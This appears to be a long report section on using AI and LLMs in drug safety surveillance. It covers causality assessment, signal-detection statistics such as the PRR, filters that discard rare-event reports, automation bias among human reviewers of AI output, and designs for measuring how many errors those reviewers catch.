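After this result, it is hard to deny that AI can exercise some medical judgement. Part of that skill should carry over to causality assessment, because a system that is good at diagnosis should also be good at listing the other causes of jaundice and choosing tests to distinguish them. The small models that Heckmann and colleagues tested were weak at identifying other causes, but that is poor evidence of how a far more capable system would perform.

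The two tasks still differ because the AI in the simulation could order a hepatitis test and get the result, while a safety reviewer can only ask the nurse whether the hospital did one. The nurse may not know or may never reply, so the reviewer often has to judge from the first email alone and needs to recognise when the evidence is insufficient. The simulated cases are a weak test of that ability because the AI could obtain the missing information.

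The answers also differ. A diagnostic case normally ends with a confirmed diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. The woman's doctors might establish that she had a drug-induced liver injury and still be unable to tell which of the two drugs caused it.

The physicians in the comparison group were generalists, so their scores do not show how drug safety specialists would do on case reports. Specialists might do better because they know the drugs, or a sparse report might give them little opportunity to use that knowledge.

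A strong diagnostic system may therefore be most immediately useful in follow-up. It could read the nurse's email, identify hepatitis results and the antibiotic dates as the details that would change the assessment most, and draft questions about them instead of sending a standard form. If the answers came back, the human reviewer would also have a better documented case to judge.

### Testing judgement on incomplete reports

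CIOMS accepts that the present division of labour may change. Its executive summary says that some AI systems "could eventually develop refined medical and scientific judgement". Its chapter on the future describes expert systems that might emulate experienced professionals and help with incomplete or conflicting evidence, though it says they may assist experts rather than replace them. These are predictions without test results, but the diagnostic study makes them more plausible than they were when the report appeared in December 2025.

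Measuring agreement with experts is a poor way to find out whether a system has reached that point, because it can't show that the system judges better than they do. A fairer test would use cases in which later information settled the question. A company could collect first reports of jaundice where follow-up later showed that the patient had tested positive for hepatitis, or that the jaundice had returned when the patient restarted one drug. It would give only the first reports to the AI and to several experts working separately, and ask each for the probability that the drug was the cause.

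The company could then check whether events that an assessor rated 70% likely turned out to be drug reactions about 70% of the time. With probabilities, it could also credit an assessor for being unsure when the report justified it, which categories such as "probable" allow only roughly. The test cases should not have been in the AI's training data, and they should include reports with as little detail as the nurse's email.

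Such a test would still cover only cases that later evidence can resolve, and these may be easier than the rest. But if the AI clearly outperformed the experts on them, the claim that nobody can show a program to be good enough would be much weaker, and the company would have a good reason to give the AI's assessment more weight in similar cases. It would have less reason to do so when a patient started and stopped two suspect drugs together, because even complete medical records might never show which drug caused the reaction.

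## Signal detection across many reports

The clinician who assessed the nurse's email could only call drug X a possible cause of the jaundice. More reports of jaundice in patients taking the drug would strengthen the case, but someone first has to notice them among millions of others. Regulators and companies use simple statistics to look for such clusters, and AI can now help with the steps before and after the calculation. It can also do harm if it removes the first few reports of a new reaction before anyone has compared them.

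### Alerts, signals and adverse reactions

Many papers use "signal" for any drug-event pair that passes a statistical threshold. "Alert" is a clearer term, because nobody has yet read the reports behind the pair.

| Stage | Meaning | Drug X |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical alert | A count passes a threshold | Four reports of jaundice where one would be expected |
| Validated signal | A reviewer has found enough evidence to justify further analysis | Four separate patients, plausible timing, nothing about jaundice on the label |
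| Established adverse reaction | Wider evidence supports a causal link | A study of health records also finds more liver injury, and the label now lists it |

The EU's 2012 implementing regulation describes validation as checking that the available documents contain enough evidence of a new, potentially causal link, or of a new aspect of a known one. For drug X, a reviewer would read the four reports, look for duplicates and other causes, and check the label. If the label already lists jaundice, the alert may be correct but adds no new information, unless these cases are more severe than the label indicates.

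A signal can also arise without an alert. One well-documented report of a patient whose jaundice returned when she restarted drug X could justify an investigation, but no threshold based on counts would flag it.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Suppose a database holds 3 million reports. Drug X appears in 300 of them and jaundice in 10,000.

| | Jaundice | No jaundice | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
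| Drug X | *a* = 4 | *b* = 296 | 300 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 9,996 | *d* = 2,989,704 | 2,999,700 |

If drug X had no connection with jaundice, jaundice should make up about the same share of its reports as of everyone else's. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the first share by the second:

PRR = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)]

PRR = (4 ÷ 300) ÷ (9,996 ÷ 2,999,700) ≈ 1.33% ÷ 0.33% ≈ 4.0

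In other words, the database would contain one report of jaundice on drug X if the drug were typical, and it contains four.

A ratio based on one or two reports means little, so screens add other conditions. *Neurotoxicity associated with ALK inhibitors*, an analysis of lung cancer drugs, uses the common conditions of a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. For drug X it is about 9, so the pair becomes an alert. If intake had lost two of the four reports, the pair would have fallen below the three-report minimum and would not have become an alert.

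Other methods use the same table. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is (*a* ÷ *b*) ÷ (*c* ÷ *d*), which also comes to about 4.0 here. The information component is a Bayesian measure that pulls results from small counts back towards "nothing unusual". One common version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected count and takes a logarithm:

log₂[(4 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5)] = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58

The method gives an alert only if the lower limit of the uncertainty range is above zero. For drug X that limit is about −0.15, so the method would not give an alert until a fifth report arrived.

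*Real world pharmacovigilance assessment of drug related perinatal depression risks* accepts a drug-event pair only if four such methods all flag it. This reduces false alarms but would delay the alert for drug X. Agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all four use the same four numbers.

### Why a high ratio is not a high risk

The table has no column for people who took drug X and had no problem, so the four reports could come from 1,000 patients or from a million. If every case had been reported, the risk would be 1 in 250 with 1,000 patients and 1 in 250,000 with a million, but the PRR would be 4.0 in both cases.

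Reports about unrelated events also change the ratio. Suppose a television programme about drug X prompts 300 people to report headaches. The drug now has 600 reports, of which four are still about jaundice, so the PRR falls to 2.0 and chi-squared to about 2. The alert disappears, although just as many patients have jaundice as before.

Real data contain similar effects. *Drug-induced Sweet's syndrome*, a study of an inflammatory skin condition, found 76 reports of the condition with the arthritis drug adalimumab, but they were too small a share of that drug's reports to trigger an alert. In European data, *Postmarketing safety of migraine prophylactic monoclonal antibodies* found a strong alert for migraine with eptinezumab (78 reports, ROR 3.94), which is taken to prevent migraine, probably because the drug failed to prevent some patients' attacks.

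The comparison group matters as well. *Safety of ozanimod and etrasimod in ulcerative colitis* compared two bowel disease drugs first with a narrower group and then with the whole FDA database. Only 46 of ozanimod's 75 alerts and 15 of etrasimod's 24 remained in the second comparison. The choice of database can matter just as much. *Atrial fibrillation signals associated with overactive bladder drugs across JADER and FAERS* found that five bladder drugs met at least one signal criterion for a heart rhythm disorder in US data, but only two did in Japanese data.

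An alert is therefore a reason to read the reports. Ranking drugs by PRR as if it measured danger would be a mistake, whether a person or an LLM did it.

### Where AI can change the result

A spreadsheet can calculate these ratios without AI. AI matters more in deciding which reports go into the table and what happens to the resulting alerts.

A company first has to decide which reports count as cases. A search for the coded term "Jaundice" would miss a narrative about yellow eyes that someone coded differently. An LLM could find it, but the company has to search the comparison reports in the same way. If an LLM finds two more cases among the 300 narratives for drug X and nobody searches the 3 million comparison reports, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) rises from 4 to 6 for no medical reason. Wu and colleagues point out that running an LLM on every report in a large database can be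 expensive, so a company might search a random sample of the comparison reports and scale up the result.

Software can also choose the comparison drugs, remove reports that seem to have another explanation, and rank the alerts for review. Ranking does little damage if someone eventually reads the whole list. But if staff only ever reach the top 50, ranking an alert 51st in effect dismisses it. A formula that gives more weight to high report counts would put new and rare reactions near the bottom.

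After that, an LLM can gather evidence by summarising the case series, finding relevant articles and quoting the labels. Omissions are especially harmful in a case series. If a summary of four jaundice reports omitted that one patient's jaundice returned when the drug was restarted, the reviewer would miss the best evidence in the series.

### Dismissing alerts for a migraine drug

The CIOMS report includes a test of two of these steps, the choice of comparison drugs and the removal of reports with other explanations. In a 2023 study, Al-Azzawi and colleagues applied their method to FDA reports on galcanezumab, an antibody that prevents migraine by blocking a molecule called CGRP. As CIOMS describes it, the method has five steps:

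1. Software selects comparison drugs using a standard drug classification and a public drug database. One was erenumab, which also acts on CGRP. Topiramate and amitriptyline treat migraine in other ways.
2. It calculates which events people report disproportionately often with galcanezumab, compared with each of these drugs.
3. For each alert, a conditional inference tree looks for other medicines that appear unusually often in the reports. The tree splits the reports into groups wherever it finds a statistically significant difference.
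4. The researchers check whether the US label of any such medicine lists the event.
5. They remove the reports that mention one of those medicines and repeat the calculation. If the disproportion has gone, they dismiss the alert.

Comparing galcanezumab with other migraine drugs stops migraine symptoms from looking like side effects. Comparing it only with erenumab, which is in the same class, could hide a reaction that both drugs cause, so the method also uses drugs from outside that class.

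| Comparison drug | Alerts dismissed | Reduction in reports to review by hand for the remaining alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Erenumab | 20.00% | 15.32% |
| Topiramate | 14.29% | 25.39% |
| Amitriptyline | 13.33% | 26.41% |

These savings are useful but modest, and the second column is an estimate. The first column may rest on very few alerts, since the percentages equal one in five, one in seven and two in fifteen. CIOMS does not report how many of the dismissed alerts were real reactions. A company would need that figure before letting software dismiss alerts by itself. The study also did not settle how many comparison drugs to use, which affects the number of alerts.

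Under the rule for removing reports, the software would remove the nurse's report about drug X because the patient also took amoxicillin-clavulanate, whose label lists jaundice. If one of the other three patients had taken the same antibiotic, only two reports would remain and the alert would disappear. But either the antibiotic or drug X could explain the jaundice in the two removed cases. If jaundice occurred mainly when people took both drugs together, the rule would remove exactly the reports that showed this.

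A safer design would show the reviewer the results with all four reports and without the two disputed ones. She could then read those two and decide how much the antibiotic explains. Medical experts in the study also checked the output by hand.

### Do language models find signals earlier?

Al-Azzawi and colleagues used a conditional inference tree rather than generative AI. This statistical method works on coded fields and gives the same result each time if its settings and data stay the same. An LLM would be more useful for the fourth step, which remained manual. It could find the passage in a label that lists the event and quote it for a reviewer to confirm.

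Little published evidence so far shows that LLMs detect signals earlier than existing methods. Kim and colleagues place only seven of their 83 studies under drug interactions and signal evaluation, and the findings they describe for those seven concern accuracy, not timing. The many false alarms in these studies could even slow detection, because someone would have to investigate each one.

To measure how early a system detects adverse reactions, researchers could feed it old reports in the order they arrived and record when it first flagged each reaction that later proved real. They would do the same with the PRR and compare the two at settings that produce the same number of false alerts. Otherwise, a system that flagged everything on the first day could score best.

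Such a replay is difficult with LLMs because their training text includes what happened afterwards. For example, the heartburn drug cisapride turned out to disturb the heart's rhythm. An LLM that flagged it after two reports might be repeating warnings published years later. A fair test needs reactions that came to light after the model's training ended, or a live trial that runs the LLM alongside the usual screen.

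LLMs might still speed up detection indirectly, by finding and coding reports better, with no change to the statistical screen. If a report of jaundice on drug X arrives every two months and the screen needs three reports to raise an alert, recovering one that intake would have missed could bring the alert forward by two months.

### The argument from rare events

The most serious objection to automating this work is that it may miss harms nobody expects. A system trained on past reports learns what reports usually look like. The first reports of a new kind of harm may look different, so the system may discard them as errors or irrelevant messages. If nobody reads what it discards, the harm continues until there are too many reports for the system to miss, or until someone discovers it another way.

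In *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance*, Kjoersvik and Bate (2022) acknowledge the concern that machine learning could filter out "black swans" as noise, but argue that well-designed systems can cope. A black swan is an event that nobody predicts, that has severe consequences and that seems obvious afterwards. Kjoersvik and Bate, who work for the drug companies MSD and GSK, write about the intake and processing of reports, not the statistical screen.

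A medical surprise does not always produce strange data. The link between cisapride and a heart problem seemed implausible to some doctors at the time, but the problem was familiar and the reports described it in familiar terms. Software could have processed the reports normally, and only their number was unusual. The same was true of reports about RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that caused a form of bowel obstruction in some infants.

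Practolol, a heart drug of the 1970s, is a harder example because it caused a previously unknown syndrome affecting the eyes, the skin and the lining of the abdomen, and the early reports were vague. Silicone breast implants posed a different problem. Few reports of suspected immune disorders reached the safety databases in time, and better processing cannot make up for missing reports.

The objection is therefore strongest for cases like practolol. Kjoersvik and Bate list several ways careless automation could miss such cases. Error-checking software might "correct" a strange but true value. A tool that removes personal data might delete a clinically important detail. Duplicate detection might treat a sudden group of similar, unfamiliar reports as copies of one case, when their similarity is evidence of a safety signal.

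### Three odd reports

Suppose drug X makes music sound slightly flat, as the epilepsy drug carbamazepine occasionally does. In January a woman writes to the company that her piano has sounded out of tune since she started the drug. In April a choir singer complains that she can no longer hold her pitch. In September a man mentions that his doorbell sounds lower than it used to.

A filter trained on the company's past emails has no examples like these. It classifies each of the first three emails as probably not about an adverse event and discards it. Each decision is defensible on its own, because pianos do go out of tune.

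The evidence is the coincidence of several similar complaints, which the filter misses because it handles one email at a time. Suppose such a complaint turns up by chance in one email in 10,000, and the company gets 300 emails a year about drug X. One would arrive by chance in about 3% of years, but three would arrive in the same year less than once in 200,000 years. A company that watched 1,000 drugs for 100 kinds of odd complaint would still see a coincidence like this every two or three years, so three emails wouldn't prove that the drug was the cause, but they would certainly justify having someone spend an hour investigating.

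The usual performance figures would not reveal the loss. If the filter finds 9,500 of 10,000 adverse events in a year, missing these three lowers its recall by 0.03 percentage points. The PRR would not reveal it either, because the emails never reach the database.

An LLM would probably do better than an older filter at the first step, because it is trained on far more than the company's emails and could recognise a change in hearing. But at the next step, it might code one report as impaired hearing, another as a voice problem and the third as a product complaint. All three would then be in the company's files, but nobody would see a pattern.

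The experiment suggests two precautions. First, the company should keep discarded messages and regularly compare those about the same drug with one another, as well as with past reports. Software that groups texts by meaning could put the messages about the piano, the choir and the doorbell together for a person to read. Second, as Kjoersvik and Bate recommend, a model should always be able to answer that it cannot make a prediction and that a person must review the case. This helps only if the model's confidence falls on unfamiliar input, which the company has to test.

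### Would people have noticed?

Without the filter, the three emails would not necessarily reach one attentive expert who reads and remembers them all. In a large company, they might go to three employees in different countries, each with a hundred other messages to process that day. Kjoersvik and Bate note that manual processing may not always have helped to identify such events either.

This is a good reply, but people and software are still not equivalent, because their mistakes follow different patterns. Suppose each employee independently has a 30% chance of passing on an odd email. Suppose the filter also passes on 30% of odd emails on average, but treats all emails about the same oddity alike.

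| | At least one of the three gets through | All three get through |
|---|---|---|
| Three employees | 66% | 3% |
| Consistent filter | 30% | 30% |

The employees are more than twice as likely as the filter to let at least one report through, which is enough if a curious reviewer follows it up. The filter is about ten times as likely to let all three through, as a screen with a minimum of three reports requires. So even if the average miss rate stays the same, automating intake does more harm to an organisation that relies on experts to notice strange cases than to one that relies on counts.

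If employees also read a sample of the discarded emails, they have some chance of seeing reports of a harm that the filter consistently rejects. To test this, the company could add invented reports of a new reaction to the incoming mail, marked so that they never reach a regulator, and count how many reach an employee. Measuring how people and AI perform together in ordinary work is harder.

The rare-event argument is a strong objection to letting software permanently discard reports without any check. It is a much weaker objection to software that sorts reports and keeps them all, particularly if reports now sit unread in a backlog.

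### The UK plan for earlier detection

On 14 October 2026, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published its strategy to 2030. Its announcement says that new technologies call for new approaches to safety and surveillance (MHRA, 2026). *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the agency has committed more specifically to using AI to identify potential safety issues with medicines earlier.

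Healthcare Today's *MHRA launches its 2030 Strategy* (2026) reports that the agency wants better access to hospital and genomic data, and plans to recruit specialists and use AI to analyse data from routine care. The agency will also work with the Health Data Research Service on real-time surveillance and simplify the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and health professionals report suspected reactions.

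The new data may matter more than the AI, because hospital records can show how many people took drug X and the PRR table cannot. If eight of 20,000 patients on drug X developed jaundice, compared with two of 20,000 similar patients on another drug, the agency could estimate the risks as 4 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000. It would still have to consider whether the groups differed in other ways, such as how many patients took antibiotics.

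Records can also reveal harms that no one has linked to a medicine, as would have been necessary in the breast implant example. They would help little with the out-of-tune piano, which few doctors would write down. The FDA already has such programmes, including the Sentinel System for medicines, according to *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management*. In the UK, *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency MHRA economic growth goals* sets September 2026 as the date for completing an early development phase of the agency's first three AI tools, but these are meant to streamline regulatory work in general.

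The strategy is a statement of intent, and showing that it works will require a baseline. In its impact report for 2024/25, MHRA counts 13 detailed benefit-risk assessments on which it gave new advice to patients or health professionals. This figure covers only actions at the end of the process, so it does not measure how many alerts staff reviewed, how many they validated or how many signals turned out to be real. A rise from 13 to 20 could mean better detection, more dangerous drugs or a lower threshold for giving advice. To judge the AI, the agency would have to publish the number of cases at each stage and the time from first report to decision, for the years before and after it introduces the tools.

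### From a dismissed alert to a changed label

Software can prepare every decision between an alert and a new warning, but experts still make those decisions. CIOMS notes that if a tool like the one for galcanezumab were used routinely, accountability would pass from its developer to a human expert.

| Decision | What software can prepare | What experts decide |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the alert | Duplicates, other suspect drugs, label text | Whether these really explain the extra reports |
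| Validate the signal | The full case series, with missing details marked | Whether the cases suggest a new causal link |
| Assess the evidence | Trial results, health-record analyses, articles | How much weight each source deserves and whether to start a new study |
| Change the label | Draft wording, labels of similar drugs | Whether the risk justifies a warning and what doctors should do about it |

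Even if drug X clearly causes jaundice in one patient in 10,000, the last decision, how to respond, depends on what the drug treats, what the alternatives are and whether regular blood tests would catch the problem in time. A warning can do more harm than the jaundice if it frightens patients away from a drug they need.

A label change also gets the most scrutiny, because the company and the regulator both examine it. In contrast, one reviewer may dismiss an alert in a few minutes, and nobody may look at that drug-event pair again. A persuasive but wrong AI summary could therefore do the most unnoticed damage when a reviewer is deciding whether to dismiss an alert. The company can limit this risk by recording the reason for each dismissal in a form that software can check. If a reviewer dismissed the jaundice alert because the patients had also taken amoxicillin-clavulanate, the next report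 of jaundice in someone who took drug X without the antibiotic should automatically reopen the alert.

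## Whether human quality control catches AI errors

Human review of AI output protects patients only if the reviewer notices the errors. In experiments, doctors who received wrong advice from an AI system often followed it, even when they had the evidence to reject it. Hardly anyone has run such experiments in pharmacovigilance, so a company that relies on its reviewers has to measure how many errors they catch itself.

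### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of mistakes, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a reviewer might approve a "non-serious" rating for the jaundice case although the email in front of her mentions two nights in hospital. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. For example, nobody might ask about the antibiotic because the record does not list it.

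Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that clinicians may look less closely at AI output that matches their own suspicions. CIOMS warns that reviewers may also reject correct output because they did not expect it. For example, a reviewer who has handled 200 harmless reports about drug X may too readily accept an AI rating of "unrelated" and reject one of "possible". Telling staff to distrust the AI would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

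People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. CIOMS cites later work by Rich and colleagues (2008), who used simple shapes on a screen to find out why. People stopped looking too early in difficult searches and tended to give the usual answer out of habit in easy ones. A forced pause before answering fixed only the second problem. By analogy, disabling the "approve" button for ten seconds might prevent careless clicks, but it would not keep reviewers from stopping partway through a discharge letter.

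AHRQ also describes a vigilance decrement, in which clinicians pay less attention over time if a system rarely makes mistakes. As a model improves, people may therefore catch a smaller share of its remaining errors.

### Doctors with faulty AI

In the most relevant trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

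| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group's leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who relied on the advice may have been even larger. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the faulty advice was worse than no advice.

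Experienced reviewers are better at catching AI errors, but they still miss too many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

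| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

One popular remedy is to have people form their own opinion before they see the AI's output. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this approach on 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system (not an LLM) that they were told was 96% accurate. Its actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

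Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Those who had to give their own answer first did no better overall, and in the last block they did worse than the others (52% against 65%). Their initial answers stayed about as accurate as before, but they lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants said unprompted that the system had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly. The system's decline was artificially steep, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong image, which may itself have confused people. Still, a company should not assume that asking reviewers for their own answer first solves the problem.

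Human review works in some settings. *For the record*, a review of tools that write clinical notes, reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, so the editors had good reason to look for them, and a misheard word often makes a sentence read oddly. According to the same review, omissions may be especially hard to spot.

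*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, also provides some evidence from ordinary practice. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation and did little better than chance, which suggests the doctors were not just copying its assessments. This may not apply to drug safety review, because the doctors saw the patients themselves, while a drug safety reviewer usually has only the documents. The analysis also did not check whether the doctors missed errors.

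### What pharmacovigilance has measured

Published pharmacovigilance projects mostly report how many corrections people made, such as the 2.4 per case in the GPT-4 extraction trial. No study seems to have planted known errors in case records and counted how many of them drug safety staff caught. The figures for automation bias come from diagnosis and medical imaging, and those for the low-prevalence effect from visual search.

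The trials with doctors may overstate the problem for some tasks. Quality control staff know that their job is to find errors, whereas the doctors were trying to reach a diagnosis. Staff can also compare most fields with a source, and spotting a mismatch between 67 in an email and 76 in the record is much easier than interpreting a mammogram.

The experiments may overstate how often reviewers catch rare errors. In the ChatGPT trial, the doctors who received faulty advice received it in half of their cases, and in the mammogram experiment 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A good extraction model might miss the reason for seriousness in no more than one case in 50, and the reviewer sees its output all day, every day. The catch rates from the experiments are therefore a reason for concern, but a company cannot use them as estimates in its risk assessment.

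### Is vigilance a weak safeguard?

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that human vigilance is too unreliable to ensure the safety of medical AI. They suggest ways to design systems that help people stay vigilant.

Others have since objected to how human oversight distributes work and blame. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, say it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In their example, a doctor who overrides an AI tool because she considers a flagged thyroid nodule harmless has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the tool was right. Christopher Myers, quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), calls the burden that assistive AI could place on doctors "almost superhuman". A legal and policy expert interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility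 vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compares the approach to sending every player except the goalkeeper off the pitch.

The thyroid example has a close parallel in drug safety. If approving a "non-serious" rating takes one click and changing it takes a written explanation, reviewers have an incentive to approve it. A company could make both choices take equal effort, for example by having the reviewer mark the source passage that supports her decision. A "non-serious" rating may have no such passage, so she could instead confirm separately that each seriousness criterion is not met.

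Some critics go further and argue that adding a person can make a good system worse. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, expect AI alone to become better than doctors with AI at many tasks that require thinking but no physical procedure. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out their evidence, including a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Combining people and AI improved results where people were better than AI, but gave significantly worse results than AI alone where AI was better, partly because experts tend to override good advice. In the heart-sound experiment, too, participants scored 81% in the first block, while the AI alone scored 90%.

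One of the article's four authors runs Curai Health, and another has invested in Curai and OpenAI. These financial interests in medical AI are a reason to examine the evidence carefully, but they don't make the meta-analysis wrong.

The argument deserves stronger replies than it has received so far. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, asks whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them. His question is about what patients prefer, not which arrangement makes fewer mistakes. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, urges caution, citing medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. This is a better objection, since much of the evidence for AI comes from simulated cases. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis of doctors working with LLMs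 produced estimates too imprecise to show whether the combination generally helps.

The claim that people make AI output worse holds only if the AI performs better than people on its own. A company can test this for date extraction, but not yet for causality assessment, which has no agreed answers to compare against. The reviewer's role also matters, because a reviewer who may change anything can spoil correct output, while one who only searches for missed hospital stays has much less opportunity to.

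Adler-Milstein and colleagues' narrower claim, that human review of an output is not evidence that the output is right, is well supported. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* makes the related point that formal responsibility for a text is different from effective control over its errors. Explanations from the AI won't necessarily give reviewers that control. Wu and colleagues report that explanations of a model's output often add to the user's mental workload and may not match how experts reason.

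### How many errors remain

A hypothetical example shows the effect of missed errors. Suppose a company receives 100,000 cases a year, of which 30,000 are serious, and its model wrongly rates 2% of the serious cases as non-serious.

Errors before review = 30,000 × 0.02 = 600

| Share that reviewers catch | Caught | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 480 | 120 |
| 50% | 300 | 300 |

Each remaining error is a serious case that may miss its deadline. If the model never rates a non-serious case as serious, the 600 errors are among 70,600 cases rated non-serious, or about one in 118. Volunteers missed 30% of targets when targets appeared at a similar rate, one in a hundred. At three minutes per case, reading all 70,600 would take 3,530 hours. That is more than seven hours per error caught if reviewers catch 80% of the errors, and nearly twelve if they catch 50%.

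Suppose a new model misses only 0.5% of serious cases, or 150. If reviewers still caught 80% of these errors, 30 would remain. If they became less attentive and caught 50%, 75 would remain. That is still fewer than the old model's 120, but a much smaller improvement than the two models' test scores would suggest. If reviewers caught only 20%, 120 errors would remain, the same number as with the old model.

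Reviewers can also introduce errors. The original model correctly rated 29,400 cases as serious. If reviewers checked these too and wrongly changed 1% of them, they would create 294 new errors. Even if they caught half of the model's 600 errors, 594 errors would remain after review, almost as many as without it. The company could prevent most of the new errors by letting one reviewer raise a rating to "serious" but requiring a second person to agree before anyone lowers it.

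### What a clean sample proves

Checking a sample costs much less, but a clean sample proves less than people tend to assume. If a fraction *p* of records contain an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen records contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, the company needs the highest *p* for which that chance is still 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, if the company checks 300 records and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need to check about 30,000 records without finding an error, which is more than 40% of all the cases rated non-serious.

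One per cent of 70,600 is 706, so a sample of 300 with no errors would not rule out that all 600 misses were present. If they were, about 8% of such samples would still contain none. An average sample would contain two or three, which should prompt an investigation, but nearly 600 would remain uncorrected unless staff then rechecked the rest.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If the reviewer notices only half, finding no errors in 300 records shows only that the true error rate is below about 2%, and the company would need 600 such records to show that it is below about 1%. It is therefore better to have two people read 300 records carefully than to have one person skim 600.

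A pooled sample gives little information about any one subgroup. If the 300 records cover 12 languages equally, each language has 25. Even if all 25 Portuguese records have no errors, up to about 11% of Portuguese cases could contain them.

### Six ways to check

| Design | What happens | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full checking | A person compares every record with its source | Rare errors and omissions |
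| Random samples | A person checks a small share of records | Most individual errors, and faults confined to a small group |
| Confidence-based routing | People check the cases where the model is least sure | Errors the model makes confidently |
| Planted errors | The company adds known errors and counts how many reviewers catch | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Blind double review | Two people process the same source separately and compare results | Errors that both make |
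| Second model | Another model reads the source and flags disagreements | Errors that both models make, and facts missing from the text they receive |

Sending reviewers only the least confident ratings can save much of the reading if the confidence scores are informative. Suppose the least confident tenth of the non-serious ratings, 7,060 cases, contains 60% of the 600 misses. About one in 20 of these cases is wrong, which gives reviewers more reason to stay alert. If they catch 80% of the 360 errors, 312 of the 600 remain. Checking every non-serious rating with a 50% catch rate would leave 300 but take ten times as much reading. However, routing leaves the 240 confident errors unreviewed. The real number could be much higher, such as 2,400, and only checking a sample of the confident cases can show this.

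Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch them. CIOMS suggests adding simulated errors in a training environment. Planting them in live work would give a more realistic result, because staff in training know they are being tested, but the company would have to remove every planted error before submitting the cases.

Suppose the company changes 100 correctly rated serious cases to "non-serious", and reviewers catch 60. In the same period they catch 240 real errors of that kind. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 240 ÷ 0.6 = 400 real errors, and reviewers missed about 160. With only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 50% and 70%, so the number missed could be between about 100 and 240. Obvious planted errors would make the reviewers' catch rate look higher than it is. The test may also make reviewers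 more attentive while it runs.

In blind double review, the second reviewer must not see the first reviewer's record or the AI's, because two people who look at the same draft can both accept the same plausible but wrong date. Even independent reviewers make some of the same mistakes. *Machine learning algorithms for systematic review* (2019) used 5,749 articles on animal research that two people had screened, with a third settling their disagreements. The team trained a model on these decisions, then rechecked the 75 articles where the model's score differed most from the human decision. The model was right about 47 of them, including 36 relevant articles that people had wrongly excluded.

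That is a good example of how to use software to check people and other software. A second model could read all the emails behind the non-serious ratings and list the few hundred most likely to describe a serious event. It should work from the original documents, without seeing the first model's answer.

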